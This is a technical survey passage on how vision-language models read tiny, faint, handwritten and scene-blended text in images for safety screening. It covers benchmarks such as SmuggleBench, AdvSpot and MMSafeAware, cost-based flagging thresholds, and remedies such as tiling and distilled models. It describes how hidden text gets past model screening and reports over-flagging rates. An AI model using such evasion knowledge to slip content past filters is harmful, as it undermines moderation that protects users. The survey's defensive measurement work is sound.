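Other benchmarks use harmless inputs that look risky to test whether a model reacts to surface cues. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MMSafeAware, which contains 1,000 image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination. Another 500 pairs include an image or text that seems unsafe alone but is harmless in context, such as a request to print the first chapter of a book whose copyright has expired.

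Of these pairs, GPT-4V missed 36.1% of the typical unsafe ones and flagged 58.9% of the benign ones. (The abstract gives 59.9%, which does not match the detailed results.) Its $d'$ was about 0.1, compared with 3.0 for people. Claude 3 caught every typical unsafe pair but flagged 98.9% of the benign ones. It still had the best overall score of any model, 66.7%, the same score a model would get by flagging everything.

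A prompt asking for safe answers raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's recall from 75.0% to 80.9% and its false positive rate from 60.7% to 68.8%, while $d'$ stayed at about 0.4.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the benign pairs are still difficult for some newer systems. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested content-screening models on 428 of these pairs. The best, PerceptGuard, wrongly flagged 42.5%, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 wrongly flagged 78.3%.

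*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on unsafe requests and on harmless ones with sensitive surface cues, such as violent idioms and questions about games. The table shows the share of each type of request that models handled correctly. The $d'$ values are rough because they count every failure on a harmless request as a refusal.

| Model | Unsafe requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | $d'$ |
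|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% | 0.9 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% | 1.9 |

Qwen3-VL-8B ranked first on safety and last on harmless requests, while Ovis2.5-9B had the opposite problem. Their nearly equal $d'$ suggests that they differ mainly in their thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Current commercial models do even better on less deceptive material. On the original MSSBench chat images, the seven models tested by Barrios and Barrios misjudged 3.5% to 18.2% of the safe cases and 17.5% to 50.3% of the unsafe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 missed the fewest unsafe cases (17.5%) and misjudged 5.7% of the safe ones.

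Little of this over-flagging involves hard-to-read text. *DUAL-Bench* comes closer because it puts the instruction inside the image, such as a question about how to bake a cake, and checks whether the model will describe it.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$, the average cost per image is

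$$\pi(1-H)C_M + (1-\pi)F C_F$$

The operator can calculate the total harm from missed text and false alarms for each threshold or model, and choose the one with the lowest total. The harm from each error depends on what happens next. A false alarm takes perhaps a minute of work if the flag sends a post to a reviewer, but if the flag deletes the post, a user who did nothing wrong loses it. A privacy tool that wrongly covers a shop sign does little damage, whereas one that leaves a home address visible may do a great deal.

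The next table gives the total weighted error for the earlier 100,000 images, in units of one false alarm. The last row uses a hypothetical false positive rate of 20% for the tuned model, to show the result if ordinary web images made the model look better than it is.

| Choice | A miss costs 50 false alarms | A miss costs 200 | A miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
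| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard prompt | 6,000 | 19,600 | 46,700 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, four-step prompt | 8,400 | 20,800 | 45,800 |
| Tuned model | 8,900 | 10,900 | 14,900 |
| Tuned model, 20% false positives | 20,700 | 22,700 | 26,700 |

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, using the tuned model is roughly half as bad as having no filter, and using the four-step prompt is slightly worse than having no filter. But if the tuned model's true false positive rate is 20%, it too is worse than no filter. The decision can therefore depend on how well the harmless test images represent real uploads.

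If a model gives a reliable probability $p$ that an image is harmful, the rule for a single image is to flag it when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing text is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag any image with more than about a 0.5% chance of containing that text. Few models give probabilities that reliable, so the operator usually has to choose a cut-off score by testing on labelled images.

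For open models, Barrios and Barrios calculate such a score from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

$$s = \log \frac{P(\text{UNSAFE})}{P(\text{SAFE})}$$

The model normally answers "unsafe" when $s$ is above zero, but zero is often a poor cut-off. On MSSBench chat, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of pairs, but only 69.8% of its verdicts were right. The best single cut-off would have raised the share of correct verdicts to 79.0%. Most of the remaining gap came from safe and unsafe scenes with overlapping scores, which no cut-off can separate.

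Setting the cut-off at the average score of a batch needs no labels, and it worked well when half of the scenes were unsafe. It fails when that share changes. In batches containing only unsafe scenes, a combination of two models flagged only about half of them. On a platform where one image in 1,000 is harmful, the same method would probably flag about half of the harmless uploads.

A cut-off chosen on labelled unsafe examples kept the miss rate close to 10% regardless of the share of unsafe scenes, but it wrongly flagged 35% to 80% of safe scenes, depending on the benchmark. The prompt's wording also changed how much a better cut-off could help, so an operator should settle the prompt before calibrating the cut-off and recalibrate whenever the prompt changes.

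Each type of text needs its own check, because a single cut-off can hide a complete failure on one type. If a model gets no evidence from blended text, its $d'$ for that text is zero, and it flags harmful and harmless examples at the same rate. To catch 90% of the harmful examples, it would have to flag 90% of the harmless ones.

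## Finding which visual factors predict failure

Results for each type of text are useful only if a label such as "low contrast" means about the same thing in each test. SmuggleBench and AdvSpot both report scores for tiny, low-contrast, handwritten and blended text, so their results can be compared. The table shows the extraction rate on SmuggleBench and the share of questions answered correctly on AdvSpot, both in percent.

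| Text | SmuggleBench: GPT-5 | SmuggleBench: Gemini 2.5 Pro | SmuggleBench: Qwen3-VL-235B | AdvSpot: GPT-5.1 | AdvSpot: Gemini 3 Flash | AdvSpot: Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 18.2 | 40.2 | 25.1 | 45.7 | 68.6 | 57.1 |
| Low contrast | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 28.6 | 74.3 | 48.6 |
| Handwritten | 15.8 | 44.4 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Blended into a scene | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 17.1 | 11.4 |

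Blended text is the hardest of the four types in every column, but the order of the other three varies. On SmuggleBench, low-contrast text is much harder than tiny or handwritten text for all three models, while on AdvSpot it is the easiest type for Gemini 3 Flash.

Newer models don't explain the difference between the two tests, because Qwen3-VL-235B read 6.5% of the low-contrast text in one and 48.6% in the other. Li and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash on about a tenth of SmuggleBench, where it extracted the text from 6.3% of the low-contrast images, apparently 1 of 16.

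### How much of this is chance?

AdvSpot has 35 examples each of tiny, low-contrast and blended text, and 30 of handwriting. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ examples, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Gemini 3 Flash answered 26 of the 35 low-contrast questions, which gives an interval of 58% to 86%. Its intervals for tiny text (52% to 81%) and handwriting (39% to 73%) both overlap with this one and with each other. It scored 18 points higher on low contrast than on handwriting, but the data are consistent with a difference anywhere from −5 to 41 points.

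So Gemini's order of difficulty on AdvSpot could easily be due to chance, and results for other models suggest it is. Cao and colleagues tested 21 general models. Tiny text was the easiest of the three types for 17 of them, and handwriting was the easiest for three. Low-contrast text was the easiest only for Gemini 3 Flash, and the later Gemini 3.6 Flash did slightly better on tiny text than on low-contrast text.

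The difference between the two benchmarks is too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash's interval for low-contrast text on SmuggleBench, based on only 16 images, runs from 1% to 28%, while its interval on AdvSpot starts at 58%.

AdvSpot's types also overlap. Its 389 questions carry 420 type labels, so some questions have more than one, and a low score on one type may partly reflect the difficulty of another.

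### What a type label leaves out

Two sets of low-contrast images can differ greatly in how faint the text is, and neither benchmark publishes measured contrast for its images. In SmuggleBench's low-contrast images, letter size, rotation and surrounding noise vary along with contrast, so the low-contrast score measures the combined effect of all four.

Qwen3-VL-235B's scores support this explanation. Its odds of reading a text (successes per failure) were about 2 times as high on AdvSpot as on SmuggleBench for handwriting and 4 times for tiny text, but 14 times for low-contrast text and 16 times for blended text. The two largest differences are for the two types that SmuggleBench's team generated artificially. The figure for blended text is rough because it rests on about three successes in one benchmark and four in the other.

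The hint in each of AdvSpot's questions probably raises its scores. The scoring rules also differ, but this is unlikely to explain AdvSpot's higher scores because its rule is stricter. AdvSpot gives credit only if the answer appears in the reply as an unbroken string, whereas SmuggleBench accepts the right characters in any order.

Scores can vary just as much within one team's tests. Cao and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on three sets of images in which a pattern covers the text. The model read 74% of the texts in a set of generated images, 27% in AdvSpot and 4% in a set with other kinds of patterns. People had confirmed that the images in the last set were readable.

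Which types of text are hardest also depends on whether a test measures finding text or reading it. Among AdvSpot's 13 types, Gemini 3 Flash's boxes overlap the true ones least on low-contrast text (37.5%), but its accuracy on that type is its second highest. For letters encoded in patterns of lines, the overlap is 80.7% and the accuracy is 11.4%. An error of a few pixels lowers overlap more for small boxes, but that can't explain why the model finds most of the line patterns and reads so few.

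### Changing one factor at a time

A more informative approach is to keep the words fixed and change a single visual property. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) does this with REST+, a test that presents 1,085 multiple-choice questions as images. Each question appears in three fonts at three resolutions, plus one version in colour. The researchers checked by eye that the text was legible at the lowest resolution. The table gives the share of questions that each model transcribed with every letter and digit right at each resolution, in dots per inch.

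| Model | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Mistral Small | 73.9% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.8% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.9% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 95.1% | 96.2% | 96.3% |

Halving the resolution from 200 to 100 dots per inch lowered these models' accuracy by about 2 points at most. Halving it again, to 50, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 35 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by only 1. As in the test of readable size, accuracy drops sharply below a resolution that differs by model, so an average effect per dot per inch would describe none of them well.

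InternVL3-14B was equally accurate at all three resolutions. It uses about 1,600 image tokens whatever the resolution, so each letter covers about the same share of a token. The size of the letters as the model receives them should therefore predict failure better than the file's resolution.

Font had little effect on how accurately models answered questions they had transcribed correctly. For most models, accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the three fonts, even though one was cursive. The comparison excluded questions the model had misread, so any misreading caused by a font would not appear in these results.

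Liu and colleagues counted every question in *VISTA-Bench* and did find an effect. A brush-style handwriting font lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 68.5% to 64.5%. Presenting questions as images instead of text lowered GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's accuracy by 3.1 points overall, but by 9.2 points in the brush font and 7.7 points in very small type. These results are consistent with the loss Sun and colleagues found with a handwriting font. However, the fonts also differ between studies, and "cursive" is as imprecise a label as "low contrast".

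In Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests, accuracy improved with larger type, peaked at 32 to 48 points, and levelled off or fell slightly at 64, where lines wrap more often. An analysis that assumes accuracy changes linearly with type size would miss this pattern.

Most of the models that van Sprang and colleagues tested answered more questions correctly when the text was coloured than when it was black, and several improved by more than 5% in relative terms with red or yellow text. This is surprising because pure yellow on white has a brightness contrast of only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if only faintness mattered, accuracy should have fallen. The gains may be due to chance, since each colour appeared on only about 180 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points at 80% accuracy. This comparison also left out questions that the model had misread. Still, the result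 is a good reason to record differences in hue as well as in brightness.

### Resolution thresholds for ASCII art

Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, came closer to a full analysis of several factors. In ASCII art, many small characters together form a picture, in this case one large offensive word. The study used 20 English and 20 Chinese words, eight kinds of small character, and ten image sizes from a tenth of full scale to full scale. Eight models classified the emotional tone of each image, and the answer "negative" counted as detecting the word. For every combination of model and character type, Hua and West fitted a logistic regression on the scale $r$:

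$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta r, \qquad r_{0.5} = -\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of detection and $r_{0.5}$ is the scale at which it is one half.

Detection fell significantly as the image got larger in 37 of the 62 testable combinations and rose significantly in none. Blended text also gets harder to detect as the image grows, whereas small print gets easier. At full size, the small characters are legible and seem to distract the model from the large shape.

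The thresholds differed widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B had a positive threshold for every kind of character. Llama 4 Maverick had a threshold of −0.48 even for solid blocks, the easiest kind. No image has a negative scale, so the model detected fewer than half of the words at every size tested. For one kind of character, the estimate for Grok 4.1 Fast was −6.37, with an interval from −56 to 43. The threshold is not meaningful when size hardly affects a model.

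These thresholds are hard to interpret because the study scored whether the model called an image negative, rather than whether it read the word. For example, Gemini 3 Flash transcribed the disguised swear word "8ss" correctly but called the image neutral, which the study counted as a failure to detect the word. The study also included no harmless words, so a model that called every image negative would have scored 100%.

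The analysis also treats each image as independent, even though the same 40 words appear at all ten sizes, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Because it fits each combination separately, it doesn't test whether two models' slopes differ by more than chance.

### Why the factors belong in one analysis

Averaging over types of text can be misleading. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank their two-layer images, the models went from reading the outlined phrases to reading the shaded ones. Averaged over both kinds of phrase, the models read roughly half at either size, so size appeared to make no difference.

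In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Studies that vary one factor at a time can't detect interactions. REST+ combines every font with every resolution, so it could reveal interactions between the two, but van Sprang and colleagues analyse them separately.

How hard people find an image might also predict where models fail, though weak evidence so far suggests otherwise. *Visible Yet Unreadable*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested models on overprinted English words. Recognition rates ranged from 39% to 56% for words such as "keyboard" and "password", while no model recognised "hardware" or "checksum". The paper reports that human perception does not reflect this difference in difficulty. But people read all of these words, so their accuracy can't show which were harder. Reading time could, because text that everyone can read is not always quick to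 read, as Tu and colleagues' one-second viewing test suggests.

None of these studies fits letter height, contrast, script and background in a single statistical model, and none compares how long people need to read each image with whether vision-language models fail on it. Other studies may have done this.

### A regression that would separate the factors

A tester could separate these factors by measuring them for every image and fitting them together.

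| Factor | Measurement | Value in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Letter height | Cap height in pixels, in the copy the model receives | $h = \log_2(\text{height}/8)$ |
| Contrast | Brightness contrast between letters and surroundings, in the same copy | $c = \log_2(\text{contrast}/0.1)$ |
| Script | Latin letters or Chinese characters | $s = 0$ or $1$ |
| Background texture | Amount of fine detail around the letters | $x$ from 0 (plain) to 1 (busiest) |
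| Human reading time | Median time people take to read the text correctly | $t = \log_2(\text{seconds}/2)$ |

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of height, contrast or time counts as one step. The contrast of blended text must be measured after blurring, because its letters are made of objects that each have light and dark parts.

If $p$ is the chance that the model transcribes the text exactly, the regression for reading is

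$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_h h + b_c c + b_s s + b_x x + b_t t + b_{hc}\,hc + b_{hx}\,hx$$

The last two terms are interactions. The $hc$ term allows contrast to matter less for large letters, and the $hx$ term allows a busy background to reduce the benefit of larger letters.

The safety verdict needs its own regression, since a model can read a threat and pass it or flag an image it can't read. Let $q$ be the chance that the model flags the image, let $r$ be 1 if it read the text and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the text is harmful and 0 otherwise. A simple version is

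$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = g_0 + g_{ry}\,ry + g_x x$$

Here $g_{ry}$ measures how strongly the model reacts to harmful text it has read, and $g_x$ measures how strongly it reacts to a busy background regardless of the words. A real analysis would also include $r$, $y$, height and contrast as separate terms.

### An example with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the reading regression gives $b_0 = 1$, $b_h = 2$, $b_c = 1$, $b_s = -0.5$, $b_x = -1.5$, $b_t = -0.6$, $b_{hc} = -0.5$ and $b_{hx} = -1.5$, and the verdict regression gives $g_0 = -3$, $g_{ry} = 5$ and $g_x = 1$.

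A faint English note with a contrast of 0.05 has $c = -1$. If people read it in 4 seconds, $t = 1$, and if its letters are 8 pixels high on plain paper, $h$ and $x$ are both 0. The log-odds that the model reads it are $1 - 1 - 0.6 = -0.6$, a 35% chance. If the note is harmful, the model flags it 88% of the time when it has read it and 5% of the time when it hasn't, so the overall chance of a flag is $0.35 \times 0.88 + 0.65 \times 0.05$, or about 34%. The table gives the same calculation for larger letters and a busy background.

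| Letter height | Background | Read | Flagged if harmful | Flagged if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | Plain | 35% | 34% | 5% |
| 16 pixels | Plain | 87% | 77% | 5% |
| 8 pixels | Busy | 11% | 21% | 12% |
| 16 pixels | Busy | 25% | 33% | 12% |

Doubling the text height raises the reading rate by 52 points on plain paper but only 14 on a busy background. Researchers who tested only plain paper would recommend larger images for every problem.

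When harmful notes are in small letters on a busy background, the model flags 21% of them but reads only 11%. About half of those flags are on notes it hasn't read, and it also flags 12% of harmless notes on the same background. Recall alone wouldn't show either problem, because it measures only the share of harmful notes that the model flags.

### Collecting the data

Five heights, four contrasts, three backgrounds and two scripts make 120 combinations. With 20 random codes for each, the test has 2,400 images, three times as many as the full eye exam. If three people each read every image, at about 5 seconds per image, the reading takes 10 hours in total. Timing should stop when a reader starts to answer, so that typing speed doesn't count.

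Testing the effect of handwriting requires several people to copy the same codes, and the regression must include a term for each writer. If a code appears in several images, the analysis also has to account for some codes being easier to read than others. Each model needs its own coefficients because thresholds differ so much between models.

Some combinations of visual factors may be impossible for a model, and a logistic regression can't estimate a finite effect when every answer in a group is wrong. Hua and West had this problem with Mistral Small, which detected nothing at any size for some kinds of character. Adding easier images helps, as does using a method that pulls extreme estimates towards zero.

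The tester should fit the regression for reading both with and without human reading time. If the effect of letter height stays large when reading time is included, small letters impair the model's reading more than they slow people down. The images that matter most for safety are those with small text that people read easily and the model misses. If the effect nearly disappears, human reading time could serve as a warning sign for images whose other properties are hard to measure.

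Finally, the regression has to predict failures on images it wasn't fitted to, and do so better than the type labels alone. The disagreement over low-contrast text would be a good test. A team with access to both benchmarks could score Qwen3-VL-235B's answers by a single rule, measure text height and contrast in every low-contrast image, and add a term to the regression for which benchmark the image came from. If that term falls close to zero, height and contrast explain the rise from 6.5% to 48.6%. If it stays large, the cause is something the regression doesn't include, such as the hint in AdvSpot's questions.

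## Reducing the errors and checking the cost

No single remedy works for every kind of hard text, and a remedy for one kind can make another harder for a model to read. Small print needs more pixels, but a word blended into a scene gets easier to read when the image shrinks. Some remedies also lower a model's scores on ordinary documents and diagrams.

### Tiles and zooming for small text

A user can preserve small print despite a service's limit on image size by cutting the photo into overlapping pieces, called tiles, and sending them at full resolution. Vohra and Xu sent an overview of each photo followed by four tiles, or nine if the photo's long side was at least 4,000 pixels. Neighbouring tiles overlapped by a tenth, so a small detail on a border would usually appear whole in one of them.

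The kitchen photograph, at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, would give nine tiles of roughly 1,400 by 1,100 pixels. Current Claude models accept images of that size without shrinking them, so the batch number's capitals would stay 8 pixels high instead of falling to just over 4. But the overview and tiles together would use four to five times as many image tokens as the single photo.

In two-step zoom, the model first sees the whole photo and gives the edges of the region it needs. A second request contains the overview and that region, cut from the original with a margin around it. Together, the two requests used about 40% as many image tokens as tiles did. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the 601 questions about large photos.

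| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Cutting the photos into tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for Claude and Gemini. Sol gained 33 points, but that was because OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the photos and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. On the accepted photos, Sol scored 79.0% without tiles. Gemini's highest resolution setting, which needs no cutting, added only 4 to 6 points.

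Tiles help even when the photo hasn't been shrunk. On the 304 questions where Claude received the photo at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo.

With Claude, an operator can save tokens by sending the whole photo first and adding tiles only if Claude replies that it can't tell or gives a confidence below 70. Compared with tiling every photo, this lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points and used 62% to 70% as many image tokens. With two-step zoom as the fallback, the loss was at most 3 points and the share of tokens fell to 36% to 39%. The same rule lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.7 to 3.7 points, because it gave many of its wrong answers with high confidence. Vohra and Xu recommend using two-step zoom every time with Gemini.

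These savings may not carry over to screening or privacy work. Each test question told the model what to look for, but a tool that removes addresses gets no such clue. If the model misses an envelope in the background, it can't request a closer view of it and may not report any uncertainty. Tiling every image is safer for these tasks.

Splitting a photo into tiles also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a system judges nine tiles separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tiles, it will flag about 8.6% of harmless photos, assuming the errors are independent.

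### Letting the model choose its view

Xu and colleagues trained VACoT, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that can crop, resize, rotate, flip or denoise an image, or trace its edges, before answering. On the AdvOCR benchmark, the original model scored 13% and VACoT scored 55%. When prompted not to use these tools, VACoT scored 22%, so most of the gain came from using the tools.

The training reward favoured correct answers that used no more than two tool calls, and the model learned to use its tools mainly on hard images. It used no tools for 67% of questions on OCRBench, a test of ordinary reading, compared with 13% on AdvOCR.

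Xu and colleagues also tried tools to adjust brightness and contrast, but dropped them after manual checks showed a negligible effect. If that also holds for faint text, an operator can do little beyond sending the image at full size, so that shrinking doesn't make the strokes even fainter.

### A second, smaller copy for blended text

Adding a smaller copy of the image helps with text blended into a scene, because shrinking removes the fine texture that hides the letters. Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B each original image and a copy at one eighth of its width and height. The model's score on SquintBench rose from 26.5 to 59.0 ANLS.

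The extra copy also lowered accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, from 86.7% to 52.4%. The DocVQA score fell only from 95.9 to 95.4, so a tester who checked only documents would have missed the larger drop.

An operator could avoid this by leaving the ordinary request unchanged and sending the small copy in a separate request that asks only for hidden text. But the small copy has to help the particular model, and replacing the original image with it barely helped Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra on SquintBench.

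### Training a model to do without the smaller copy

Peng and colleagues then trained the model to read the original image alone as accurately as it does when also given the small copy. Their method uses two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a "student" that changes during training and a "teacher" that stays fixed.

1. The student receives only the original image and writes a transcription, which may be wrong or empty.
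2. The teacher receives the original, the small copy and the correct transcription.
3. At each point in the student's answer, both models calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After training, the student works alone, with only the original image.

The measure of distance in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the student gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the teacher gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

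$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose the student gives a 90% chance to an empty answer and 10% to starting a transcription, while the teacher gives the reverse. The divergence is then about 0.37, and training pushes the student towards transcribing.

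Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the correct answer as its target. The teacher's probabilities also show which other characters look plausible, and this seems to help the student learn without losing other skills. The next table compares the methods. OCRBench scores are out of 1,000.

| Method | SquintBench | AI2D | DocVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 879 |
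| Small copy added | 59.0 | 52.4 | 95.4 | 834 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 | 722 |
| Training with the teacher | 88.6 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 833 |

Training with the teacher gave by far the best result on blended text and kept most of the model's other abilities. However, the model's score on documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0. This loss matters because it widened the gap to a perfect score by about 70%, from 4.1 points to 7.0.

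Most of the small copy's benefit came from having any small second image, so the copy may not help in quite the way the method's design suggests. With only the correct transcription, the teacher produced a student that scored 41.8. Adding the small copy raised the score to 88.6, while adding a small copy of a different image instead raised it to 78.6.

One possible reason is that the second image made the teacher less likely to favor empty answers. Peng and colleagues looked at 123 cases in which the untrained student was about to report no text in an image that contained some. A teacher given only the transcription favored the empty answer in 106 of these cases, while a teacher also given the matching small copy favored it in 5.

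The trained model seems to read the letters, unlike the model fine-tuned on SmuggleBench, which flagged many images whose text it couldn't transcribe. When the team replaced the image tokens covering the letters with an average of the background, accuracy on a synthetic test fell from 90.5% to 71.5%. Replacing the same number of background tokens made almost no difference. But the method can't recover barely visible letters. On the most thoroughly hidden text in another synthetic test, the trained model did no better than the original, within the margin of error.

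Every image in SquintBench contains hidden text, so a high score doesn't show whether a model also invents text in ordinary scenes. Before using a high-scoring model, an operator should run it on scenes with no text.

### ArmorOCR's gains by type of text

Cao and colleagues used a similar method to train ArmorOCR from Qwen3-VL-8B. In the first stage, the teacher receives the correct text, a description of the disguise and a copy of the image that has been changed, for instance flipped or resized, to make the text easier to read. In the second stage, the model writes eight answers to each question and earns rewards for correct text and accurate boxes. Training then makes the better answers in each group more likely.

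ArmorOCR answered 57.1% of AdvSpot's questions correctly, compared with 29.8% for its base model. Almost all of the gain came from a few types of text.

| Type of text | Examples | Base model | ArmorOCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended into a generated scene | 35 | 5.7% | 82.9% |
| Letters built from symbols | 35 | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Letters built from lines | 35 | 2.9% | 54.3% |
| Letters built from dots | 30 | 23.3% | 63.3% |
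| Covered by a pattern | 30 | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Handwritten | 30 | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| Low contrast | 35 | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Tiny | 35 | 60.0% | 57.1% |

The first five types account for 93 of the net 106 extra correct answers, counted by type. The declines on low-contrast and tiny text were only one question each, which is not evidence of harm, but there is no sign of improvement either. An operator who saw only the average might choose ArmorOCR to read small labels, where it had no measurable benefit.

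On SmuggleBench, the extraction rate rose from 26.1% to 33.0% for tiny text and from 3.0% to 6.5% for low-contrast text, but fell from 31.7% to 27.0% for handwriting. The rate for blended text rose from 0% to 8.2%, far less than on AdvSpot.

The hints in AdvSpot's questions may account for some of that difference. Unfamiliar image generators don't seem to explain it. Cao and colleagues also tested blended text from two generators they had not used in training, and ArmorOCR read 76% of it, compared with 20% for the base model. A large gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a gain on an operator's own images.

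ArmorOCR's scores on three general reading benchmarks stayed close to those of its base model. Because it processes each image only once, it took 0.8 seconds per AdvSpot question, compared with 47 seconds for Thyme, a model that edits images as it works. Most of the computing happens before the model is used. Preparing the data and training the model took about 3,600 accelerator-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran).

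### Hawkeye's training for small and blurred text

Hawkeye targets small text. Tang and Shin fine-tuned two Qwen3-VL models on 6,734 frames from their walking-backwards videos, then trained them further with a reward based on each transcription's F1 score. They also enlarged every image threefold. On frames with text 20 pixels high or less, F1 rose by 14.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

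Each frame's label comes from the clear opening shot, so training may reward a model for guessing words that are no longer legible. Two results suggest that Hawkeye did more than learn to guess. Before training, the smaller model added 1.83 words that weren't in the text for every word that was, and after training it added 0.80. Both models' character accuracy also rose by about 7 percentage points on the smallest rows of computer-generated letter charts, which offer little context for guessing.

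Neither model got significantly worse on any of the ten ordinary reading sets, and the smaller one improved on RIMES, a set of handwritten letters. In a separate test with smart glasses, the larger model read 26 of 37 objects better than before and 5 worse. But Tang and Shin trained and tested Hawkeye mostly on crops of single objects. A system that handles whole scenes would first need another model to find and crop each object, and would miss any text the cropping model overlooked.

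### Searching several views for known messages

For a moderator with a list of banned words and symbols, the system that Chen and Soydaner published in July 2026 takes a different approach. It makes seven versions of each image: the original, one with higher contrast, one showing edges, three that separate shapes from the background, and one with heavy blur. It processes a picture of each banned message in the same seven ways and compares the matching versions. The score for message $j$ is proportional to

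$$S_j = \sum_{k=1}^{7} w_k\, s_{jk}$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between the image and the message in version $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that version. A small network sets the weights for each image. It usually gives blur more weight when the hidden message is fainter. The component that judges whether the image is harmful uses the weighted image features.

Averaged over harmful and harmless images, accuracy was 79.5% with the original view alone, 89.1% with the views weighted equally and 93.2% with weights chosen for each image. Simple filters without training revealed more hidden messages but also caused more false alarms, so their accuracy reached at most about 60%. A moderator who blurs every image can also expect more false alarms.

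The trained system made 58 errors on 1,170 test images, of which 41 were misses and 17 were false alarms. The published rates imply that about 990 of the images were harmful and 180 were harmless, so the system missed about 4% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. It made fewer false alarms than misses only because most of the test images were harmful, so on a platform where harmful images are rare, most of its flags would be false alarms.

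The method works only for messages in its library, so it could not find an unknown phone number or a patient's name. Moderators can add new messages without retraining, although accuracy fell on unfamiliar families of symbols. Chen and Soydaner recommend human review, and the system supports this by showing reviewers the message it matched and the view it relied on.

### An order of work

Developers should first measure the failures on images from the system's own users, with a transcription and a verdict for each image. They should then choose a remedy for the most harmful kind of failure, rather than the remedy with the best average benchmark score.

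| Failure | First remedy to try | Main thing to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Small print | Tiles, or two-step zoom when the question identifies the target | Cost, and false alarms per photo |
| Faint text | Full-size images, then human review | Strokes that people can read in the original |
| Blended text | A separate request with a smaller copy, or training for an open model | Diagrams, documents and scenes without text |
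| Handwriting | A model that does well on the same kind of writing, with a way to mark unreadable words | Names, numbers and doses |
| Text read correctly but judged wrongly | Clearer rules, or training on judgements | Harmless messages with similar wording |

The next step is to run the old and new versions on the same images and count both the errors fixed and the errors introduced. A remedy that corrects 60 errors and introduces 20 has the same net effect as one that corrects 40 and introduces none, but the 20 new errors may be worse than the old ones. The retest should include harmless images with the same kind of text, images without text, and the ordinary documents and diagrams that the system handles.

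Finally, send the cases where the model is unsure to people. They should also check a random sample of the images in which the model reported no text, because a silent miss never appears among the unsure cases. If reviewers find no missed text in a sample of $n$ images, the highest miss rate $r$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05$$

With 300 images, $r$ is about 1%. If the reviewers do find missed text, those images belong in the next round of tests.
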